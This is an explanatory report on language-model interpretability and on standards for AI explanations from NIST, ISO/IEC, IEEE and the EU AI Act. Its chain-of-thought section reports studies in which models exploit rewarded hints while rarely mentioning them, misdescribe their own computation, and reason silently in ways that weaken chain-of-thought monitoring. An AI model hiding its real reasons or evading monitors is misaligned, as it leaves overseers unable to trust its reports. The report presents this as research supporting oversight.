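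In language models, Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to neurons that develop new functions from their original ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

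The 90% figure is approximate, as Cammarata says. It depends on how weak an activation one considers and on what counts as a single function. Someone who counts a "Titanic" neuron as having one function even if it also responds to steam engines will get a higher figure than someone who doesn't.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with tests that depend less on such judgements. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and the researchers measured how well another model could use it:

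- The second model could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- It could estimate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting those estimates in place of the real values undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that any estimate could have undone.
- It could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

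The 95% comes from an easy comparison. A description such as "fires on mentions of Colorado" will separate mentions of Colorado from random text, but it might not separate them from mentions of Utah. The 73% is better evidence, because a vague description would produce poor estimates.

Anthropic published related findings in November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times it pushes the model towards the token "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. The neuron would look polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire, and an automated description of what makes it fire doesn't mention the name.

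Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because the same neuron may still contribute different concepts at different times. They also found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after someone changes many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

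Other work supports this view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that splitting a model's activity into neurons gives as few active parts as splitting it with sparse autoencoders. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that neurons store concepts on top of one another. Such storage creates interference, and a model that used it everywhere would suffer too much noise. Linsefors expects the compression to happen in the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, where there is more need for it.

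If these researchers are right, ordinary training already produces parts that people can read, and nobody needs a second network to find them. The explanation would come from the model itself rather than from an approximation, but it would still be very long. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, although these make up a smaller share of the total.

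| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At 286,000 neurons per token, a 500-token answer involves 143 million activations, too many for a person to follow even if every neuron had a perfect label. In the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, Tigges and colleagues also left untouched a block that processes every token. The post finds that including this block raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

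testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire results came from. Descriptions that work on familiar text might fail on nonsense, on attempts to trick the model, or on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. People most need to predict a model's behaviour on inputs like these, because they can usually guess what it will do with ordinary ones.

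Labelled neurons can still be useful to an expert who knows what to look for. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in modified models.

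### Training a model with most of its weights at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits small by design. They trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

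To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average activation. The researchers then counted the connections in that circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary *dense* models with the same overall prediction error. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the model was using it.

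The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the model reaches the end of the quoted text, attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

A second circuit determines whether a list of items needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. The calculation below simplifies this process and uses an invented threshold of 0.15.

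| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One (correct) |
| List inside a list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two (correct) |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two (wrong) |
| Long list inside a list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | One (wrong) |

Anyone who understands the circuit can predict the errors in the last two rows without running the model. Gao and colleagues predicted both errors and confirmed them on the real model. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list error. The circuit is a fully prospective explanation, since it came from the model itself and people could use it to predict the model's behavior on inputs they hadn't tried. Tests of post-hoc attributions produced little that was comparable.

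The result covers very little of what a language model does, though. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. Other circuits are messier. Even the bracket circuit has 283 connections to the rest of the network, and they doubt that anyone could have traced it without knowing the task in advance.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ran a broader check that doesn't start from a chosen task. They took surviving weights one at a time, removed each from the model and recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for where the weight matters, and the researchers scored the rule by

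recovery = 1 − (E₁ − E₀) / (E₂ − E₀)

E₀ is the model's normal prediction error, E₂ is the error with the weight removed everywhere, and E₁ is the error with the weight kept only where, according to the rule, it matters. If removing a weight raises the error from 2.00 to 2.10, and restoring it where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.02, the recovery is 0.8. To pass, a rule needed a recovery of at least 0.75, and restoring the weight everywhere except where the rule applies had to give a recovery of no more than 0.25. The rule also had to apply to at most half of the text, because a rule that the weight always matters would otherwise score perfectly.

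| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed on one new text | Passed reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

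The last column is the fairest comparison, since many rules that looked right on one text failed on others. Sparse training helps, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a rule that passed. But most of the surviving weights in a model designed to be readable still lack a short description that stays accurate on other texts. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

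Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues did not manage to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider the method infeasible for *frontier* models, the most capable ones at any time. But they found that increasing a model's size while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to read, so the trade-off between capability and readability isn't fixed.

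Their alternative is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model much more likely to write a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Used this way, the sparse model is a surrogate for the dense one, so people would have to check how well the two agree.

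### Building named concepts into the model

Researchers have to work out what each part of a weight-sparse model means, whereas the parts of a concept layer are named in advance. The models that grade knee X-rays from bone spurs and joint gaps use such a layer. A general-purpose language model needs far more concepts than a model for knees. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling, a model with more than 100,000 concepts, and the project's goal is millions.

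Steerling's concept layer is additive. In its simplest form, such a layer scores each possible next token t by

score(t) = c₁w₁(t) + c₂w₂(t) + … + cₙwₙ(t)

where cᵢ is how active concept i is at that point in the text and wᵢ(t) is how strongly the concept favours the token. The formula is a points table with a row for every concept. A user can see which concepts contributed most to a word, and an operator can set a concept to zero to suppress it without retraining the model. What the user can't read is how the network arrived at the value of each concept. Predicting the next word from the prompt alone is therefore as hard as before.

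Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes the first large version, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company reports performance close to that of models trained on two to seven times as much data. This suggests that the concept layer reduces ability only modestly at this size, but other companies' models differ in too many ways to isolate the layer's effect. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without it. In June, the company reported in its summary of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that ability and interpretability both improved as it increased computing power a thousandfold. If that trend continues, a concept layer is more promising at frontier scale than weight sparsity.

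The harder issue is whether the concepts match their labels. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't drive its decisions. In a strictly additive layer, each concept affects the score by exactly the amount shown, but its value may also carry information unrelated to its label. Researchers could easily demonstrate this leakage with two concepts and ten digits, but it would be much harder to rule out with 100,000 concepts and unlimited text.

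One partial check is to increase a concept's strength inside the model and read what the model writes. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) does this for models with 1.3 billion weights, using 100 simple concepts such as "religion", "space" and "war". For each concept and each strength, the model continues 30 openings taken from news stories. A separate language model then gives the text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how far it has shifted towards the concept and one for fluency. The fluency rating matters because a model that only repeats the word "war" has shifted far towards the concept but produces useless text. A high score shows that a concept can steer the text, but not that it accounts for what the model writes when nobody is steering it.

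Other designs do not use named concepts. Hewitt and colleagues' Backpack language model (2023) gives every word in its vocabulary several fixed *sense vectors*, lists of numbers that capture different aspects of the word's meaning. It predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors for the words so far. People can inspect what each sense vector contributes, though an ordinary neural network computes the weights. The Backpack needed 170 million parameters to match the prediction error of a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. PRISM, a 2026 design, builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* notes that both models are much smaller than Steerling.

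### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Most users of language models see only the text a model writes, not its neurons or concept values. This text often includes a *chain of thought*, the working that the model writes before its answer. The model can also write an explanation afterwards if asked. Both are easy to read, but neither is necessarily faithful to how the model reached its answer.

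*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. Asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. That method is valid, but it did not match how the model had computed the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek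 R1's in 39%.

They also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to choose that answer more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint in their written reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases, so someone reading only that reasoning would rarely have learned why the answers were wrong.

Rates of unfaithful reasoning are much lower when nobody plants a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models consistently answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. The researchers found this pattern in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude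 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The two studies don't conflict, because a model may leave out a hint that it can use without working through any steps, yet still reason consistently about comparisons.

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a language model has to write out its reasoning on hard enough tasks, because it can't do the whole calculation internally. In their experiments, models could hide this reasoning from an observer only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions written by people.

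This protection weakens as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduces a technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given moment. The technique revealed reasoning that never appeared in the output. Explanations drawn from a model's internals can therefore be used to check what it writes.

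An unfaithful explanation could still help people predict what a model will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested this with counterfactual simulation, which asks observers to predict a model's answers to altered questions. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models, though how much they helped depended heavily on how the researchers altered the questions.

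*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) ran the same kind of test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, with 7,000 altered cases about health, business and ethics. The models' own explanations gave the predictors, which were also language models, between 11% and 37% of the largest possible improvement in accuracy. A predictor that was right 80% of the time without an explanation would be right between 82% and 87% of the time with one. Explanations that a different model wrote for the same answers helped less, even when that model was stronger, so models seem to have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading, and a reader can't tell which ones.

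Models do worse at the kind of explanation a refused loan applicant needs. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether models could edit an input to change their own prediction. They usually succeeded, but with far bigger edits than necessary. When asked for the smallest edit that would change the prediction, they tended to suggest one that was too small. An applicant who followed that advice would be refused again. Testing the altered application on the model would be safer than relying on its advice.

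### Evidence at frontier scale

We still lack evidence that explanations of neurons and circuits can predict a model's whole outputs. Tigges and colleagues showed that a description can predict when a neuron fires, but a user wants to know what the model will write or do. testingthewaters usefully proposes that an explanation should at least be more informative than the prompt alone. Researchers could test this by writing down predictions based on a model's neurons before running it on unusual inputs, then comparing them with the predictions of people who saw only the prompts. The neuron-based predictions should also beat forecasts from ability profiles, which need no access to the model's internals.

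Weight-sparse models are unlikely to reach the frontier, so their value for explaining frontier models depends on what they reveal about dense ones. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and see whether their circuits recur in larger models. They also suggest bridging a sparse model to a frontier model on one narrow kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. The sparse model would explain the dense one only if it predicted the dense model's behaviour on inputs outside its training, as the bracket circuit predicted errors on long lists.

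Cost has not so far been such a barrier for concept-layer models, but nobody has published one that comes close to the most capable language models. Its developer would need to show how much less capable the layer makes the model at equal computing power, and how much the model's behaviour changes when its labelled concepts carry only the information their names imply. One way to test the second would be to round the concept values, as researchers do with small concept bottlenecks.

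Frontier models already write out their reasoning, so the tests can start now. The published rates come from particular models and hints, and the reports on Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that these rates can get worse from one release to the next. A developer who relies on chains of thought would have to measure the rates again for every new model, on the decisions where a hidden reason would do the most harm.

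## What standards bodies have asked of explanations so far

Developers who test their explanations currently choose their own tests. One lender might report how often its surrogate agrees with its model while another reports a deletion score, and a customer couldn't compare the two. Standards bodies try to reduce this confusion by defining terms, developing methods of measurement, publishing guidance, and writing specifications precise enough to check a product against. Most of these documents are voluntary, but a standard becomes binding if a law refers to it or a buyer writes it into a contract.

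NIST is a US government agency that specializes in measurement and doesn't regulate AI companies. It usually leaves formal standards to private *standards developing organizations*, where interested experts work towards a text they can all accept. This can take years, so NIST is now trying to speed up the process with "zero drafts". It chooses a topic, publishes a concept paper, revises a full draft in response to comments, and submits the result to one of these organizations, which will probably change it further.

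The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish AI standards. Their members are national standards bodies, so their standards reflect international agreement but have no legal force of their own. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also publishes standards.

The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Once the Commission lists one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then demonstrate its compliance itself.

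### NIST's four principles

The 2021 report by Phillips and colleagues sets out four principles for AI systems that are intended or required to be explainable:

- *Explanation*: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- *Meaningful*: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process.
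- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The fourth principle covers two kinds of failure. Someone might give a bird classifier a photograph of an apple, which is outside its subject, or a photograph of a bird too blurred to identify. In both cases the system should report that it can't give an answer instead of naming a species.

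The loan model could use a limit like this. An applicant who has never borrowed has low debt and no missed payments, so the formula gives her at least 70 points, although the lender has no evidence about how she repays loans. If the developers designed the model for people with a credit history, a system that followed the fourth principle would refer her to a member of staff.

Phillips and colleagues don't specify how accurate an explanation must be or how much confidence is enough, so an auditor couldn't use their report to fail anyone. A company can still use it to organize its thinking, and they describe the principles as a guide for later work on measurement.

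### Explanations in advance under the four principles

Several parts of the NIST report allow for prospective explanations. The first principle covers reasons for a process as well as for an output, and a process exists before any case arrives, so a published points table would qualify. The report also treats a self-interpretable model as its own explanation, because a person can follow any input through it, including the details of an application that nobody has submitted yet.

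Phillips and colleagues also sort explanations by how much a person can interact with them. A *declarative* explanation answers a fixed question, such as why the system refused a loan. In a *one-way interaction*, the user chooses what to ask, which would include moving the sliders on a what-if screen. In a *two-way interaction*, the system can ask questions back. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no two-way examples and found that most existing methods were declarative.

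Disclosing a system's knowledge limits in advance is useful too. If the lender says in its leaflet that the model doesn't cover first-time borrowers, these borrowers know before applying that a person will have to look at their case.

However, the principles don't require any of this. A lender could keep its formula secret and still satisfy all four principles by sending each refused applicant an accurate, readable letter and referring unusual cases to its staff. The report distinguishes self-interpretable models from post-hoc explanations but doesn't recommend one over the other.

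It also offers no test of knowledge limits. Phillips and colleagues review tests of whether explanations are meaningful, such as forward simulation, and whether they are accurate, such as deletion tests and ROAR. They leave out the fourth principle, knowledge limits, because they knew of little work on evaluating it. Yet an incorrect statement of a model's limits can mislead people as badly as a false explanation. If the leaflet wrongly says that the model handles self-employed applicants well, people will rely on the model when they shouldn't.

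In the report's discussion of risk, Phillips and colleagues warn that several explanations together could expose a company's trade secrets, and they ask how many a user would need to understand the system. For the loan model, a user would need at most eight, since eight queries would reveal every score. NIST lists this as a danger to manage, but an applicant who wants to predict the lender's decision would welcome it.

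### What the commenters wanted

The 2021 report revises a draft that NIST published in August 2020. NIST lists comments on the draft from more than 50 people and organizations. Some of their requests were incompatible.

Rudin (2020) thought the draft should have given priority to interpretable models. It assumed that developers would build a black box and then explain it, and it treated interpretable models as an afterthought, even though research on them is much older. She asked NIST to distinguish problems with meaningful inputs, where she sees no benefit from complicated models, from problems such as image recognition. She also wanted a warning that methods such as LIME produce approximations rather than explanations and are suitable only for low-stakes decisions.

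NIST accepted some of this. The final report summarizes Rudin's position in words close to those she suggested, and it replaces the draft's term "self-explainable" with "self-interpretable". But she had written that nobody should ever accept a black box for a high-stakes decision if an equally accurate interpretable model may exist, and the report softens this to "avoid". It also presents the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as a disagreement between researchers, not a question her evidence has settled. Its description of LIME has no warning about high-stakes use, although a later part explains how a dishonest developer can fool such tools.

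Google (2020) objected that the draft seemed to assume every AI system needs explanations. The draft's first principle called for reasons for "all outputs". Google pointed out that the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so nobody could follow an explanation that accurately traced one of its outputs. It preferred general documentation, such as a *model card*, which describes a system's design, limits and appropriate uses. Google also argued that after a system causes harm, outside analysis may be more useful than explanation features built into every product.

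The final wording drops "all outputs" and allows reasons for "outputs and/or processes". This requires less of companies, which can now satisfy the first principle with a general description instead of explaining individual decisions to the people affected. It also makes the principle much easier to meet with prospective explanations, which have to describe the process because there is no output yet. Rudin and Google wanted nearly opposite things, but the change that suited Google also helps anyone who wants lenders to publish readable models.

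Banks and technology companies asked NIST to match explanations to risk. In *Comments on the Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the Bank Policy Institute (2020), which represents large US banks, wrote that banks may demand better explanations from a lending model than from a fraud-detection model. It also complained that NIST's draft focused on outputs and neglected how a company governs a system over its whole life. Some models retrain automatically, so a bank may have to reassess how explainable they are.

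The institute's letter also quotes Randal Quarles, then a governor of the US Federal Reserve, on an alternative to explanation. After a sudden stock market crash, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move outside certain ranges. They didn't insist on being able to predict what every automated trading program would do. Circuit breakers limit the damage from unpredicted behaviour, but they work only where someone can stop the system and wait, so a similar pause wouldn't help an applicant whom a system has refused.

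Commenters disagreed about whether people are a fair standard for AI. Phillips and colleagues review evidence that human explanations are unreliable. In experiments on *choice blindness*, for example, people readily give reasons for choices they never made. Montgomery and Rossi (2020), in *IBM Response to Draft NISTIR 8312*, concluded that people working with AI shouldn't necessarily have to meet a higher standard than people working alone. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, feared that readers would take human performance as good enough and asked NIST to call it a baseline rather than a threshold. The final report still calls human performance a benchmark and leaves open how much better machines should be.

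The Future of Life Institute also considered knowledge limits perhaps the most important of the four principles. It suggested several areas of research that NIST could draw on, such as methods for detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. It argued that a single confidence figure wouldn't be enough because it mixes different kinds of uncertainty. The lender's model might report low confidence about an applicant because similar people have repaid about half the time, or because its training data included no one like her. Only the second case is outside the model's knowledge limits. NIST's final report kept the principle but didn't address how to test it.

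The institute also suggested that the definition of an output include the actions of AI agents, with a self-driving car as the example, and the final definition covers both.

Peter Denno, an engineer at NIST, came closest to asking for the distinction between explaining in advance and explaining afterwards. His *Thoughts on ITL's Draft Paper on ML Explanation* (2020) separates two kinds of causal account. *Type causality* describes a repeatable pattern that people can use to make predictions, such as "a missed payment leads to refusal". *Actual causality* concerns a single event, and people study it to decide what or who was to blame, as in "your application failed because of the payment you missed in March". Denno thought this distinction could sharpen NIST's division between global and local explanations, but the final report doesn't use it.

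In *Comments on NIST AI Principles*, the US Council for International Business called it critical that nobody use NIST's principles as metrics for testing or certification. Participants at a January 2021 workshop told NIST that being able to measure explanations against accepted standards would make explainable AI more trustworthy. Panelists there also confirmed that explanations are needed at every stage of a system's life, which would include the stages before it makes any decisions.

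### NIST's work since 2021

In January 2023, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. It lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of the characteristics of trustworthy AI and defines both terms much as Broniatowski does. The framework recommends that organizations explain, validate and document their models, but lets them choose between a readable model and a post-hoc explanation.

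The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Explainability is not on that list. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework among its future products, and no release appears to have followed by the start of December.

NIST seems to have stopped developing its work on explainability as a separate subject. Its web page for that work, *AI Research* (2020), describes a team that would develop measurement methods and eventually write a "metrologist's guide to AI systems", a guide for measurement specialists. The page now carries a notice that NIST no longer updates it.

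The laboratory behind the four principles has a broader AI programme, which it now calls its "SI" programme because an executive order of September 29, 2026 told agencies to use the term "super intelligence". NIST lists five areas where the programme aims to have an impact:

1. testing and evaluation
2. resources to help people make informed decisions
3. US leadership in standards
4. uses in particular fields, such as manufacturing
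5. using AI to improve productivity

Explainability isn't named in any of them, but it could come under the first, which covers trustworthiness, or the second. Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, mainly evaluates the abilities and security of the most capable models.

The main new document on testing is *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that NIST published in August and left open for comment until October 6. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own goals. The organization puts its AI system through a series of "events" and collects data on whatever it wants to measure. A lender could measure how well applicants understand its explanations, but NIST doesn't mention explanations in its summary of the framework.

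One of NIST's two zero drafts gives a general framework for testing and evaluation without specifying methods, and NIST intends it to fit with ISO/IEC's standards on AI testing (NIST, 2025). The other, released in full in July 2026, lists what developers should or could include in public documentation about models and datasets. Explainability isn't on NIST's list of other topics it might take up if the project continues.

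The documentation draft is still relevant to prospective explanation, because people can read a system's documentation before the system makes a decision about them. But an applicant couldn't work out her own result from a lender's documentation unless it included the points table.

### ISO/IEC's guide to explanation methods

The most detailed document on the subject is ISO and IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), also known as TS 6254. It is a technical specification (TS), a type of document that ISO uses when a subject is still developing and it is too early for a full international standard. TS 6254 describes methods and helps people choose between them, so it contains little that a company could fail to comply with. The official copy costs 204 Swiss francs, which will put off most people who want to know what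 explanation they can expect from a lender.

An ISO/IEC draft from March 2025 separates post-hoc from designed-in explanation. It defines a *post-hoc explanation* as one built by analysing a model after training or development. A model has *intrinsic interpretability* if its structure or content holds its decision process in a form that people can understand. Access to the structure isn't enough, since one with millions of parameters doesn't usually count as understandable.

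The draft also splits "black box" into two terms. A *closed box* gives outsiders only its outputs. One example is a lender's secret points table, which would be easy to interpret if published. An *opaque box* lacks intrinsic interpretability, as a large neural network does even if anyone can download it.

Other definitions cover all of a system's behaviour, including its future decisions as well as its past ones, and an explanation can identify causes that may affect those future decisions. *Behavioural accuracy* is how well the outcomes that an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. One way to measure this is to ask people to predict outputs using an explanation, as Hase and Bansal did.

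The ISO/IEC draft defines an explanation more loosely than NIST does. Under the draft, an explanation can express either a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a *justification*, which is information sufficient to choose that decision whether or not the system used it. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of her high debt, and she also has a recent bankruptcy, which the model has no input for. The bankruptcy might justify the refusal, so citing it seems to fit the ISO/IEC definition. NIST's third principle would exclude that explanation as inaccurate, and it wouldn't help her predict the model's next decision.

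The draft covers the two approaches almost equally, with about ten pages on post-hoc methods and eight on inherently interpretable components. It also lists interactive exploration tools as a form of explanation, and it covers explainability from the first idea for a system to its retirement. An annex deals with problems such as over-interpretation, information overload and overly persuasive explanations. The draft presents the methods as options for different needs and doesn't recommend trying an interpretable model first.

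### IEEE's levels of transparency

IEEE 7001-2021 comes closer than the other documents to ranking prospective explanations above post-hoc ones. The standard covers the transparency of autonomous systems, including robots, vehicles and software such as medical diagnosis tools. It defines levels of transparency for different groups of people, so that a buyer can specify a level and an assessor can check it. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield et al., 2021) describes the draft standard's levels for users roughly as follows.

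| Level | What the user gets | What this might mean for a loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A decision and no other information |
| 1 | Written information, with general principles and example scenarios | A leaflet with sample applications and their results |
| 2 | Interactive training material | Practice applications on a website |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system has just done | "Why did you refuse me?" |
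| 4 | An explanation, on request, of what the system would do in a given situation | "What if I paid off my debt?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | Guidance that changes as she fills in the form |

Levels 1, 2 and 4 give people information before the system acts on their case, and explaining what the system would do in a hypothetical case ranks above explaining its last decision. The levels for accident investigators concern recorded data, much like the data that would be stored by the flight recorder Shneiderman wants for every robot.

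The standard doesn't distinguish between explanations from a readable model and those from a surrogate. A lender could offer level 4 by letting applicants query its real model or an imitation of it, and applicants couldn't tell from the level alone which they were using.

IEEE's guide to explainable AI, IEEE 2894-2024, covers types of technique, when to use them and how to evaluate them. Its summary includes no preference for readable models. A separate project, P2976, set out to define what a system must do to count as partly or fully explainable.

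### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act creates legal duties, most of them for *high-risk* systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. Two of its articles deal directly with explanation.

Article 13 requires the company that develops a system to make it transparent enough for the organization that uses it, which the Act calls the *deployer*, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. A bank that buys a credit model would therefore have this information before assessing anyone, but Article 13 gives the bank's customers no right to it.

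Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people the right to ask the deployer of an Annex III system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision about them and the main elements of that decision. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

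Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires general information for the organization in advance, and Article 86 requires an explanation for the individual afterwards. Neither article distinguishes post-hoc methods from readable models. A bank could meet Article 86 by reading the reasons off a points table or, if the result is clear and meaningful, by fitting a surrogate to a black box. The Act doesn't specify how faithful the surrogate must be.

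A ruling on the GDPR suggests how courts might interpret similar words. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice heard the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but telling someone how different data would have changed the result might be. The ruling favours faithful counterfactual explanations, which companies can produce from any kind of model.

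CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight to support the Act, but they are behind schedule. Partly because of this delay, EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

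Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the postponement doesn't seem to cover it, so the right has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But it covers only systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. A refused loan applicant may therefore have to wait until December 2027 to use the right.

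## What a standard for prospective explanations would need

The published proposals closest to a standard for prospective explanations are for either models that people can read or research on the inner workings of neural networks. Neither would guarantee that a loan applicant can work out the lender's decision before she applies.

### Who has asked for a change

Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024) wrote *Explainable AI Policy* for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They ask governments to distinguish ante-hoc from post-hoc explanations, which few policies do. They call post-hoc explanations "guestimates" and want policy makers to set "no-go" zones for them, depending on the type of use and its impact. For high-impact uses such as health care and criminal justice, they also want governments to consider mandatory standards, audits and certification.

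By "ante-hoc" they mean that the model itself is readable, not that customers can see it in advance.

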